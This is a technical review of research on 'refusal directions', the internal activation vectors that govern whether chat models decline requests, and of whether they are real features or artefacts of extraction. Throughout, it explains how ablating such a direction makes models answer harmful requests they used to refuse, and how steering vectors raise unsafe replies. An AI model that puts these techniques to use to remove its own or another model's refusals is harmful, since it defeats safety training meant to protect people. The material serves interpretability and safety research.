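# Refusal directions in language models: real features or products of how they are extracted

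## What a refusal direction is and how it is tested

A refusal direction is a vector in a language model's internal activations that affects whether the model declines a request. The model refuses fewer harmful requests when researchers remove the vector, and it also refuses harmless ones when they add it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) set out the standard method and reported both effects in 13 open chat models.

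Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline dangerous ones. The training adjusts billions of weights and doesn't require a simple result, so there was no obvious reason to expect that one vector could switch refusal on or off. Researchers disagree about whether this vector is a feature the model computes with, one of several directions that all carry refusal, or a by-product of the prompts and calculations used to extract it.

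### The residual stream and the chat template

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector, often of several thousand numbers. Every layer then updates this vector in two steps. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token position at a time, processes the result. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector:

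x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running vector is called the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token position, called an activation, is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a probability for each possible next token.

In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that this does not hold in practice and tentatively attributes the discrepancy to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm. Most work on refusal nevertheless looks for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the coordinates, on the hypothesis that models store concepts as directions.

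Before a chat model receives a user's request, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed frame of text and special markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. In Google's Gemma models, the text after the request consists of a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the model's turn, the word "model" and another line break. Arditi and colleagues call these the post-instruction tokens and take activations from them. Because these tokens are the same for every prompt, a difference between two activations at the same token must come from the request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) treats the token just before the reply as the model's "decision state".

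### Extracting one vector

Extraction starts from a contrast set, which is two groups of prompts that differ in the property of interest. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from published safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. They ran the model on all of them and recorded the activation at every layer l and every post-instruction position i. The difference-in-means vector is

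d(i, l) = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Its direction is the one along which the two averages differ, and its length is the distance between them.

A refusal direction can also be estimated in other ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the weights of a trained linear classifier can serve as a vector of this kind. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) use gradient descent to adjust a random vector until adding and removing it have the desired effects.

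Difference-in-means produces one candidate vector per layer and post-instruction token, so Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct, with 32 layers and five such tokens, has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by comparing their effects on the model's responses to 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, which were not used to compute the averages. To save time, they looked only at the start of each reply. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot", so they computed the log-odds that the reply's first token would be one of these.

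They then picked the candidate whose removal gave the lowest average log-odds of a refusal opening on harmful prompts, among those that met three conditions. Adding the vector had to push the average log-odds on harmless prompts above zero, where a refusal opening is as likely as not. Removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The vector also had to come from the first 80 percent of the layers, because one from the last layers could work merely by blocking the word "I". For Llama-3 8B, the selected vector came from layer 12, at the marker that closes the user's turn.

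A candidate direction is selected because it changes refusal on the validation prompts, so its success on them is not independent evidence that it works. Arditi and colleagues therefore measured its effects on 100 other harmful and 100 other harmless instructions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They also had a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judge the replies to harmful instructions, because counting phrases cannot distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense.

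### Directional ablation and activation addition

Write r for the vector d scaled to length 1. The dot product r·x, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is the component of the activation x along r. Directional ablation subtracts that component:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Activation addition adds a multiple of the vector, where α sets the strength:

x' = x + αr

Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every layer and token position but add the vector only at the layer it came from. They add d at its full length, so α equals the distance between the two means. Joad and colleagues search over strengths and use the smallest one that produces at least 90 percent refusal on harmful prompts while keeping refusal of benign prompts below a limit.

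As a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two harmless prompts give (1, −3) and (3, −1). The means are (5, 2) and (2, −2). Their difference d is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8).

| Activation | Component on r | After ablation | After adding d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean (5, 2) | 4.6 | (2.24, −1.68) | (8, 6) |
| Harmless mean (2, −2) | −0.4 | (2.24, −1.68) | (5, 2) |

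Addition moves the harmless mean exactly onto the harmful mean. Ablation makes the two means equal, because they differ only along r. It sets the component along r to 0, whereas the harmless average is −0.4, so the ablated harmful mean still differs from the original harmless mean. The vector's sign and length affect addition but not ablation.

Beyond the two basic effects, Wollschläger and colleagues require that the probability of refusal rise steadily with α, and that ablation make the model answer requests it used to refuse while preserving its behaviour on harmless ones.

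### Cosine similarity and the c² rule

Much of the evidence about refusal directions compares one vector with another. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.016 in size. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, but the overlap is still small for ablation, because removing one direction leaves about 95% of the other vector's length.

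To see why, let a be an axis of length 1, for example a direction that the model really uses, and let r be an extracted vector with cosine c to it. Split r into a part along a and a part along b, where b has length 1 and is perpendicular to a:

r = c a + √(1 − c²) b

Write s for a·x and t for b·x. The component of x along r is then cs + √(1 − c²) t. Ablating r subtracts c times this amount from the component on a, which leaves

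a·x' = (1 − c²) s − c√(1 − c²) t

If the activation has no component on b, t is 0 and ablation removes a fraction c² of the component on a. At a cosine of 0.9 it removes 81 percent, at 0.7 about half, at 0.5 a quarter and at 0.3 only 9 percent.

The rule holds for the average over many prompts if t averages to zero, and otherwise it is a rough guide. In the numerical example, if the axis a is the first coordinate, c is 0.6 and the rule predicts a loss of 36 percent. The activation (5, 0) becomes (3.2, −2.4), so its first coordinate falls by exactly 36 percent. But the harmful mean (5, 2) falls from 5 to 2.24 on that axis, a loss of 55 percent, and the harmless mean rises from 2 to 2.24.

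It also covers only the arithmetic of the activation itself. Later layers respond nonlinearly to the change, so ablating one vector may affect the other in those layers even if their cosine is 0. Wollschläger and colleagues show that perpendicular directions need not be independent under intervention.

### Predicting refusal, changing it and computing with it

Discussions of refusal directions often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that the vector predicts refusal, that changing it changes refusal, and that the model itself computes with it.

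A vector predicts refusal if the component r·x is reliably higher on requests that the model goes on to refuse. Such a vector is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a good score shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties even when the models could not use them for their task.

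Refusal is also hard to separate from harm, because the harmful prompts in a typical contrast set are the ones the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues filtered their validation and test prompts to keep harm and refusal aligned. On such prompts, a vector that tracks harm would predict refusal as well as one that tracks refusal, and they accept that their directions may represent "harm" or "danger".

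Interventions give stronger evidence, because they show that editing the activation changes behaviour. They still do not show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small network as a counterexample. It takes a number x, stores it as the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which is x. Normally, only the third coordinate contributes to the output, because the second is always 0. If the network runs on the input 1, but the component of its hidden state along the direction (1, 1, 0) is replaced with its value for the input 5, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5, as if the input had changed. This happens because the first coordinate, which the output ignores, differs between the two inputs, and the edit uses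 that difference to change the second coordinate.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task that requires choosing between two names. Patching along one direction inside an MLP layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 47 percent. After they removed the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, patching cut the preference by only 13.5 percent. For a direction in the residual stream, the cuts were 141 and 128 percent, and a cut above 100 percent reverses the preference on average. They conclude that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. This is some reassurance about refusal directions, which are residual-stream vectors.

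Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a unique steering vector cannot be identified from a model's behaviour alone. If some directions don't affect later layers, adding any of them to a steering vector gives a different vector that produces, to a first approximation, the same output. Their experiments covered five traits, including formality and sentiment, but not refusal.

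The edited activation may also be one the model would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common types of intervention, including one based on mean differences, shift activations away from those the model normally produces. They regard a shift as harmless for many purposes when it does not affect later computation, but as misleading when it activates pathways that are otherwise inactive.

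The model computes with a vector if, in ordinary unedited runs, some parts of the model write along that vector in response to a request and later parts read it to produce the refusal. This is close to what philosophers mean by representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern can in principle misrepresent the property. For refusal, a misrepresentation might occur when a harmless request produces a large component along r, so the model refuses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the need for the third condition.

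Successful ablation or addition does not by itself show that a model uses the direction in this sense. Joad and colleagues present their interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant, and say they do not attempt "to establish causal mediation".

### Robust directions, artefacts and the three views

A refusal direction is robust if it stays nearly the same, in direction and in effect, when researchers change one of the following and hold the rest fixed:

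- the sample: new prompts from the same sources
- the estimator: for example, probe weights in place of a difference in means
- the contrast set: other kinds of harmful or harmless prompts
- the layer from which the activations come
- the model.

Cosine similarity measures how much a refusal direction has changed within one model. It is meaningless between unrelated models because the coordinates of their residual streams do not correspond. For unrelated models, a result is robust if the same procedure yields a vector with the same effects in each.

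A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that it passed needs to name the test. Resampling is a comparatively easy test. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports cosines above 0.9 between directions from repeated random draws of prompts in three model families, except in the early-to-middle layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were between 0.7 and 0.8. *RAS* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.94 between directions from five prompt sets in a Llama model. By the c² rule, ablating one vector at that cosine removes about 88 percent of the component along the other. At cosines of 0.7 to 0.8, it removes 49 to 64 percent, so a substantial part of the component can remain even when the two directions differ only in the prompts drawn.

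A vector is an artefact if it predicts or changes refusal only because of the contrast set, the estimator or the intervention, and the unedited model does not write and read that vector when refusing. A vector can also be partly an artefact. If its cosine with a direction the model uses is c, a fraction c² of its squared length lies along that direction and the rest lies in other directions.

A refusal direction can be stable across samples and still be an artefact of how it was extracted. If every harmful prompt in a collection is a blunt command, each new sample will carry the same bias, and that bias will keep the vector stable. A vector may also change with the contrast set because refusal has several real parts and each set of prompts brings out a different mixture of them.

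According to the single-feature view, the model represents refusal along one direction and uses that direction to produce refusals. If so, sound extraction methods should recover the same vector, apart from estimation error, and ablating it should suppress every kind of refusal.

On the several-directions view, refusal depends on a subspace, several separate mechanisms, or a refusal cone (a set of directions that are non-negative combinations of a few basis vectors). Extracted vectors would then differ because each captures part of a larger structure that the model uses.

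On the by-product view, the vector reflects the contrast set, the estimator or the intervention more than any unit of the model's computation. The vector does affect refusal, but other vectors could have had the same effect, and the effect alone is no reason to think the model uses this one.

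## The case that the direction is one real feature

Supporters of the single-feature view treat refusal as one instance of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models encode human-readable concepts as directions in their activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis by giving each concept a vector and treating an activation as the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe a version in which each concept also has a strength:

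x = b + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

Here b is a constant, vᵢ is the vector for concept i, and sᵢ is the strength of that concept in the current activation. On the single-feature view, refusal is one of these concepts. Training teaches the model to raise the strength of refusal on requests it should decline, and later layers turn a high value into a reply such as "I cannot".

This picture also explains why a difference in means might find the refusal vector. Subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's cancels b and leaves

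d = Δs₁v₁ + Δs₂v₂ + … + Δsₙvₙ

where Δsᵢ is the difference between the two groups in the average strength of concept i. If the harmful and harmless prompts differ on average only in refusal, every other term is zero and d points exactly along the refusal vector. If they also differ in subject matter or phrasing, d contains those concepts too.

Some of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from word meanings. As *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts, the difference between the representations of "men" and "women" is close to the difference between those of "king" and "queen". Linear probes can also detect properties such as whether the model's output will be in French. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified mathematical model of text to show that next-token prediction and the solutions that gradient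 descent tends to favour together promote linear representations. Experiments on Llama 2 confirmed some of the theory's predictions. None of this work shows how models represent refusal, but it makes looking for a refusal direction reasonable.

The linear representation hypothesis is weaker than the single-feature view, because a concept can be represented linearly and still need several dimensions. Yao and colleagues point to models that represent days and months in circular patterns, which no single direction can capture. The claim that refusal needs only one direction therefore depends on experiments with refusal itself.

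### The original result in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues made that claim in 2024. They tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In every model, ablating the selected vector sharply reduced refusal of the harmful test instructions, and adding it made the model refuse the harmless ones.

In a later replication, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ablated the selected vector in Llama 3.1 8B. The refusal rate fell from 99 to 2 percent, while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. When they instead ablated two other difference-in-means candidates from the same model, the refusal rate was 100 percent with one and 55 percent with the other, and both lowered the MMLU score more than the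 selected vector did.

Together, ablation and addition support the claim that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. It is necessary in the sense that the model rarely refuses harmful requests once the component along the direction is removed, and sufficient in the sense that adding the vector produces refusals even when the request is harmless. A direction can be necessary or sufficient without being the only one. Refusal could depend on several directions, so that removing any one of them stops it, or several directions could each be enough to trigger it.

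Arditi and colleagues chose each vector for these two effects, so its success on fresh test prompts doesn't show that it is special in any other way.

But choosing one of Llama-3 8B's 160 candidates takes only about seven yes-or-no decisions. That is far too few to shape a vector of 4,096 numbers into one that controls a chosen behaviour, so the averages must already have contained such a vector.

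Yao and colleagues argue that Arditi and colleagues use one vector as two different mathematical objects, because its length matters for addition but not for ablation. They accept that both operations are well defined but object to presenting both as evidence for a single "direction" without stating which object the term refers to. Strictly, the ablation result concerns an axis, and the addition result concerns a shift of a certain size along that axis.

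### Why transfer is a stronger test

If the harmful prompts in the original sources are all blunt commands, testing the vector on new prompts from those sources cannot show whether it works because of its refusal component or because of a component for phrasing. Only the refusal component would still help in a setting where harmful and harmless prompts no longer differ in phrasing in the same way.

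Transfer also avoids much of the selection problem, because choosing a vector for its effect in one setting does not guarantee an effect in another. The vector is more likely to keep working in a new setting if it represents a single real feature than if it is a by-product of extraction, so transfer is evidence for a real feature. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the settings differ.

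### Transfer across languages

Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the English prompts of Arditi and colleagues into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. They tested each language on 572 harmful prompts, translated the replies back into English and had a safety classifier judge them. Before any intervention, Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4 percent of the harmful prompts in English, 57 percent in Yoruba and less than 8 percent in every other language.

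Ablating the English vector substantially increased compliance in the other languages, in models from four families. In the three models where vectors from German, Chinese or Thai prompts were tested, ablating them raised compliance to about 90 percent or more in all the languages where the model had previously refused reliably. Adding the English vector to Gemma 2 9B reduced its compliance to zero in most languages and from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba.

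The vectors from different languages were also nearly parallel, as the single-feature view predicts. Outside English, however, activations for harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have the same refusal direction in each language, but refuse less reliably in languages other than English because they separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly along that direction.

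Their figures only partly fit this explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the clusters were more distinct in Yoruba than in German (0.32 versus 0.22 on a standard measure of separation), yet the model complied with 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5 percent in German.

Vectors extracted from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly to most other languages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weak safety training in Yoruba, which would leave little refusal for the difference in means to capture. If they are right, this is evidence that the vector doesn't track only harmful subject matter, because the Yoruba prompts covered the same subjects. Poor comprehension of the Yoruba prompts could also be the cause. The Yoruba translations were the least faithful of those checked, scoring 72 for similarity after translation back into English, while the others all scored above 81.

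The prompts in all 14 languages are translations of one English set, which limits what the experiment can show. Translation changes the words and often the script, so the transfer is good evidence that the vector does not merely reflect English vocabulary. But each request keeps its subject and much of its form. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models often share internal representations across languages. A vector that reflected the typical content of the harmful prompts could therefore transfer as well as one that represented refusal. Wang and colleagues also note that models may encode harmfulness separately from refusal.

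### Transfer between base and chat models

Developers make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which has been trained to predict text. Because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, the two models' residual streams have roughly the same coordinates, and researchers can extract a vector from one and apply it in the other. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Base LLMs refuse too* with Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, each paired with its chat version (Vicuna 7B for LLaMA 1).

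The base models already refused 48 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 90 percent for the chat models. Both kinds refused 3 percent of harmless requests. When Kissane and colleagues added a refusal vector from either the chat or the base model, the base models refused more than 88 percent of harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals.

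Kissane and colleagues conclude that in these two families, fine-tuning strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a compatible finding, that linear probes could separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in pre-training. The chat vector's control over the base model is evidence for a real feature because it means the vector can't be a peculiarity of the finished chat model.

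The results differed for LLaMA 1. Adding vectors still induced refusals, but ablation did not suppress refusal in the base model. The base model's own vector often produced what Kissane et al. call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims it does not understand the request or is unable to help. In Vicuna, ablating the chat vector suppressed refusal, but ablating the base vector did not. Kissane et al. suggest that a single direction may not mediate refusal in the LLaMA 1 base model.

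The training data may be one reason. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later, and their pre-training data may have included ChatGPT's refusals. Kissane and colleagues also consider it plausible that the developers filtered that data or added synthetic text. In that case the "base" models had already learned from material resembling chat training, so showing that a vector works in both a base model and its chat version is a weaker test than it first appears.

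A shared training recipe weakens the inference from transfer more generally. If two models learned to decline the same kinds of harmful request with the same stock phrases, the usual contrast set could produce similar vectors in both, including any component that reflects the prompts rather than refusal. The 13 models Arditi and colleagues studied came from several developers, but they may still have had much of this training in common. *Beyond the Black Box* also describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, if several models give the same probabilities to every output, a linear property holds in all of them or in none. The outputs of real chat models do not match so exactly, but the theorem suggests that models trained to behave alike may also agree internally for that reason.

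A feature that results from a shared training recipe can still be real in each model that has it. The shared recipe does weaken the evidence that refusal takes this form in language models generally, because the 13 models count as fewer than 13 independent confirmations.

The LLaMA 1 pair is the only one of the three that clearly avoids chatbot text in pre-training, and the transfer there was only partial. Kissane and colleagues warn that LLaMA 1 is also a less capable model, which could explain the difference regardless of its data. In a later comment, they report that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection called the Pile, refused 13 percent of harmful requests. That figure measures only the model's behaviour, not the direction behind it.

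### Predicting the side effects of other steering vectors

If the refusal direction is a real feature, it should also help explain the effects of interventions unrelated to the contrast set used to extract it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They built each vector from multiple-choice questions by subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the opposite answer. They then varied each vector's strength, measured how the rate of unsafe replies to 100 harmful requests changed, and compared that change with the vector's cosine similarity to a separately extracted refusal direction.

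In five of the six models, vectors that pointed more against the refusal direction caused larger increases in unsafe replies. A vector's overlap with the refusal direction explained 85 to 91 percent of the variation in this effect in those models, but only 2 percent in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B. These figures come from tests with the one type of adversarial prompt that showed the effect most clearly.

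The trait itself was often a poor guide to a vector's effect. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems overlapped positively with the refusal direction and made unsafe replies less common. Li and colleagues also found that, on harmless requests to the Qwen models, a self-awareness vector pointing against the refusal direction reduced false refusals, while a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which aligned with the refusal direction, increased them.

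This is stronger evidence than success on new harmful prompts, because the steering vectors come from different data and serve other purposes. It is still a correlation, so Li and colleagues also removed each steering vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector. This reduced the average size of the change in unsafe replies by only 15 to 25 percent in the five larger models and by 11 percent in the smallest. The change should have nearly disappeared if that component caused the whole side effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, under the adversarial prompt used for the correlation, the average fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

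Li and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the steering vectors may also overlap with other directions that affect refusal. If vectors that oppose the extracted direction tend to oppose these as well, their cosine with the extracted direction could predict the side effect accurately even though the component along that direction causes only a small part of it. Second, later layers may respond to the rest of the steering vector by changing the component along the refusal direction again.

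The single-feature view fits the explanation based on later layers but not the one based on additional refusal directions. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by adding the edited steering vector while holding the component along the refusal direction at its normal value in every later layer. If the side effect then disappeared, that one direction would account for it.

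## The case that refusal uses several directions

Other steering vectors may change refusal because directions besides the extracted one also control it. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for such directions in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They report that regions of activation space consist of refusal directions, and that some of these directions act through separate mechanisms. A region alone doesn't establish separate mechanisms, because a single axis can also produce a region.

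### Searching for a direction by gradient

Wollschläger and colleagues find a refusal direction by optimizing a vector for the effects they want, rather than by comparing average activations. They express these effects as three numerical errors. The first is large when the model still refuses harmful requests after the direction is ablated, and the second is large when it still answers harmless requests after the direction is added. The third measures how much ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests. Gradient descent lowers the total error by changing only the vector, not the model's weights.

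Ablating the vector found by this search suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means vector, with fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 without intervention, 47.8 with the difference-in-means vector ablated and 51.4 with the searched vector ablated. Across the models, the drop in score was 40 percent smaller on average with the searched vector. Ablating the difference-in-means vector therefore removes more than is needed to suppress refusal. This result alone is consistent with the single-feature view, since the searched vector could be a cleaner estimate of the same feature.

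### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then extended the search from one vector to a region. Let b₁, …, b_N be vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to each other. The refusal cone they span contains every vector of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one λᵢ > 0

and every vector in it must meet the requirements for a refusal direction. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, containing all the directions between b₁ and b₂. The weights cannot be negative because adding −b₁ would work against refusal and could cancel the effect of b₂. Requiring the basis vectors to be perpendicular prevents the search from finding the same direction several times.

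Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and ablating them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But the weakest directions became less effective as the cones' dimension grew, and in Gemma 2 2B the drop was severe at five dimensions. Across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the decline was slower in larger models. They suggest that a larger residual stream has room for more distinct refusal directions. The residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the smallest of these Qwen models and 5,120 in the largest.

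Different directions in a cone also seem to work on partly different prompts. For each harmful prompt, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one. With few samples, this suppressed refusal more often than ablating a single direction found by search and randomly sampling the same number of replies, but as the number of samples grew large, random variation between replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

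Cones also occur outside refusal. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to simple factual statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", that the model had to judge with "Yes" or "No". They searched for directions that changed "Yes" to "No" on true statements when ablated and "No" to "Yes" on false statements when added. In Qwen 2.5 7B, directions sampled from cones of every size up to five dimensions changed the answer 100 percent of the time. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 100 percent with two dimensions but 27 percent with five.

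A vector that only made the word "Yes" more likely would pass both of these tests without representing truth. This problem affects the search for refusal directions less because that search targets longer replies. Still, as Yu and colleagues' result illustrates, a cone is defined by its effects on output.

### How one axis can produce a cone

Suppose the model uses only one axis, a, to produce refusals. For any set of perpendicular vectors, the squares of their cosines with a add up to at most 1, so N of them can each have a cosine as high as 1/√N with a. For example, the three edges that meet in a corner of a cubic room are perpendicular to each other, but each has a cosine of 0.58 with the diagonal that runs through the room to the opposite corner.

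By the c² rule, ablating one of these N vectors removes a fraction 1/N of the component along a. Directions inside the cone lie closer to a, so ablating them removes more. If directions are drawn uniformly from the cone, as Wollschläger and colleagues drew theirs, the average fraction removed is

(1 + 2(N − 1)/π) / N

| Dimension of the cone | Cosine of each basis vector with a | Removed by ablating one basis vector | Average removed by ablating a sampled direction |
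|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 33% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 20% | 71% |

As the number of dimensions grows from two to five, the average falls only from 82 to 71 percent, while the worst case falls from 50 to 20 percent. A single axis would therefore produce much the same pattern as the experiments, where most sampled directions worked but the weakest got worse as the dimension grew. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that the basis vectors, which form the edges of the cone, tend to fail first.

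A single axis would also explain another of their findings. In the Qwen models, most directions in high-dimensional cones still induced refusal when added, but many no longer suppressed it when ablated. If c is the cosine of the angle between a vector and the axis, adding the vector moves the activation along the axis in proportion to c, while ablating it removes only a fraction c² of the activation's component along the axis. If the axis ran through the center of a five-dimensional cone, adding one of the cone's basis vectors would have 45 percent of the effect of adding the axis itself, and ablating it would have only 20 percent of the effect of ablating the axis.

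A cone is therefore compatible with the single-feature view. But where ablating a basis vector does suppress refusal, anyone who holds that view has to explain why removing a fifth of the relevant component is enough. Harmful requests might be only slightly above the threshold for refusal, or later layers might amplify the reduction. If requests are that close to the threshold, small differences between directions could also determine which prompts the model answers, which would explain the prompt-by-prompt differences in Gemma 2 2B.

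If refusal depends on a single axis *a*, then removing the component along *a* from each basis vector and ablating what remains should have no effect on refusal. Nobody knows *a*, but on the single-feature view the difference-in-means vector should be close to it. In a similar test, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector and found some.

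### Representational independence

Ablating a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector can still suppress refusal by changing the component along that vector in later layers. Let v be the difference-in-means vector and r a direction perpendicular to it. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along r and 1 along v, and the next layer adds the component along r, if it is positive, to the component along v. Without ablation, the component along v rises from 1 to 4. If r is ablated, the next layer has nothing to add, so the component along v stays at 1. If later layers use v to produce refusals, ablating r suppresses refusal, even though r affects refusal only through v.

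Wollschläger and colleagues studied two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B, one of them the difference-in-means vector. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions and measured the cosine between the activation and each direction at every layer. Ablating either direction lowered the activation's cosine with the other in later layers.

They therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer in a chosen set,

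cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v)

where x with v ablated is the activation that results when v has been ablated at all earlier layers as well. Because the comparison covers later layers, it detects indirect effects like the one in the example. The condition also makes the directions nearly perpendicular if the activations have a sizeable component along each. Otherwise, ablating one would immediately remove part of the other.

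Wollschläger and colleagues penalized violations of this condition in their search. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a refusal direction for which ablating either it or the difference-in-means vector barely affected the other. They then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference-in-means vector and all earlier directions. Several of these directions suppressed refusal significantly better than random vectors, but later ones were weaker. Even the first was much weaker than the difference-in-means vector. Ablating it succeeded on about 36 percent of harmful test requests, whereas ablating the difference-in-means vectors succeeded on between 53 and 80 percent across the seven models.

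In Gemma 2 2B, refusal fell further with each independent direction that Wollschläger and colleagues ablated. Ablating four together suppressed more refusals than ablating the difference-in-means vector alone, although further directions brought diminishing returns. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no improvement, so the gain does not come simply from removing more directions. The researchers conclude that the independent directions, unlike the vectors from different layers, capture different aspects of refusal.

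A single axis could also produce additive effects, because ablating all N perpendicular vectors in the earlier calculation removes the axis completely. But these directions are also nearly perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, and four of them suppressed refusal more effectively than that vector did. If the difference-in-means vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the axis a, ablating it removes 81 percent of the component along a, and all the directions perpendicular to it could together remove at most the other 19 percent. By the c² rule, a single axis could explain the result only if its cosine with the difference-in-means vector were below about 0.71, which would put the vector more than 45 degrees away from the feature it is supposed to represent.

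The independence test is much stronger evidence that refusal uses several directions than the cones are, because the basis vectors of a cone may all overlap with the difference-in-means vector or act on it through later layers. The independence condition limits both possibilities.

The search penalises dependence between directions but does not force it to zero, and the penalty covers only the first 90 percent of the layers, so two directions could still affect the same component near the output. Separate runs of the search also gave variable results, and Wollschläger and colleagues kept the best of five candidates at each step. The evidence that the directions' effects add together comes from one model with about 2 billion parameters.

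The training targets are another limitation. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised each direction to make the model produce example replies, which they had generated using the difference-in-means vector. They ablated the vector to obtain answers to harmful requests and added it to obtain refusals of harmless ones. Since all the directions were optimised to reproduce that vector's effects, it is unsurprising that they affect replies in similar ways. The targets do not force the directions to be similar internally, because the search compares only the model's outputs. However, a direction that produced a different kind of refusal would have scored badly, and Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

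Changing only the text of the prompt also reduced the component along the first independent direction. Prompts can therefore affect this component, but the result doesn't show that the model uses it when refusing an ordinary harmful request.

### Directions learned during safety fine-tuning

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found several directions without optimising any vector to control refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recognise adversarial prompts and compared its activations before and after. For each layer, they fitted a linear map that predicts the new activation from the old one:

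x_after ≈ Wx + b

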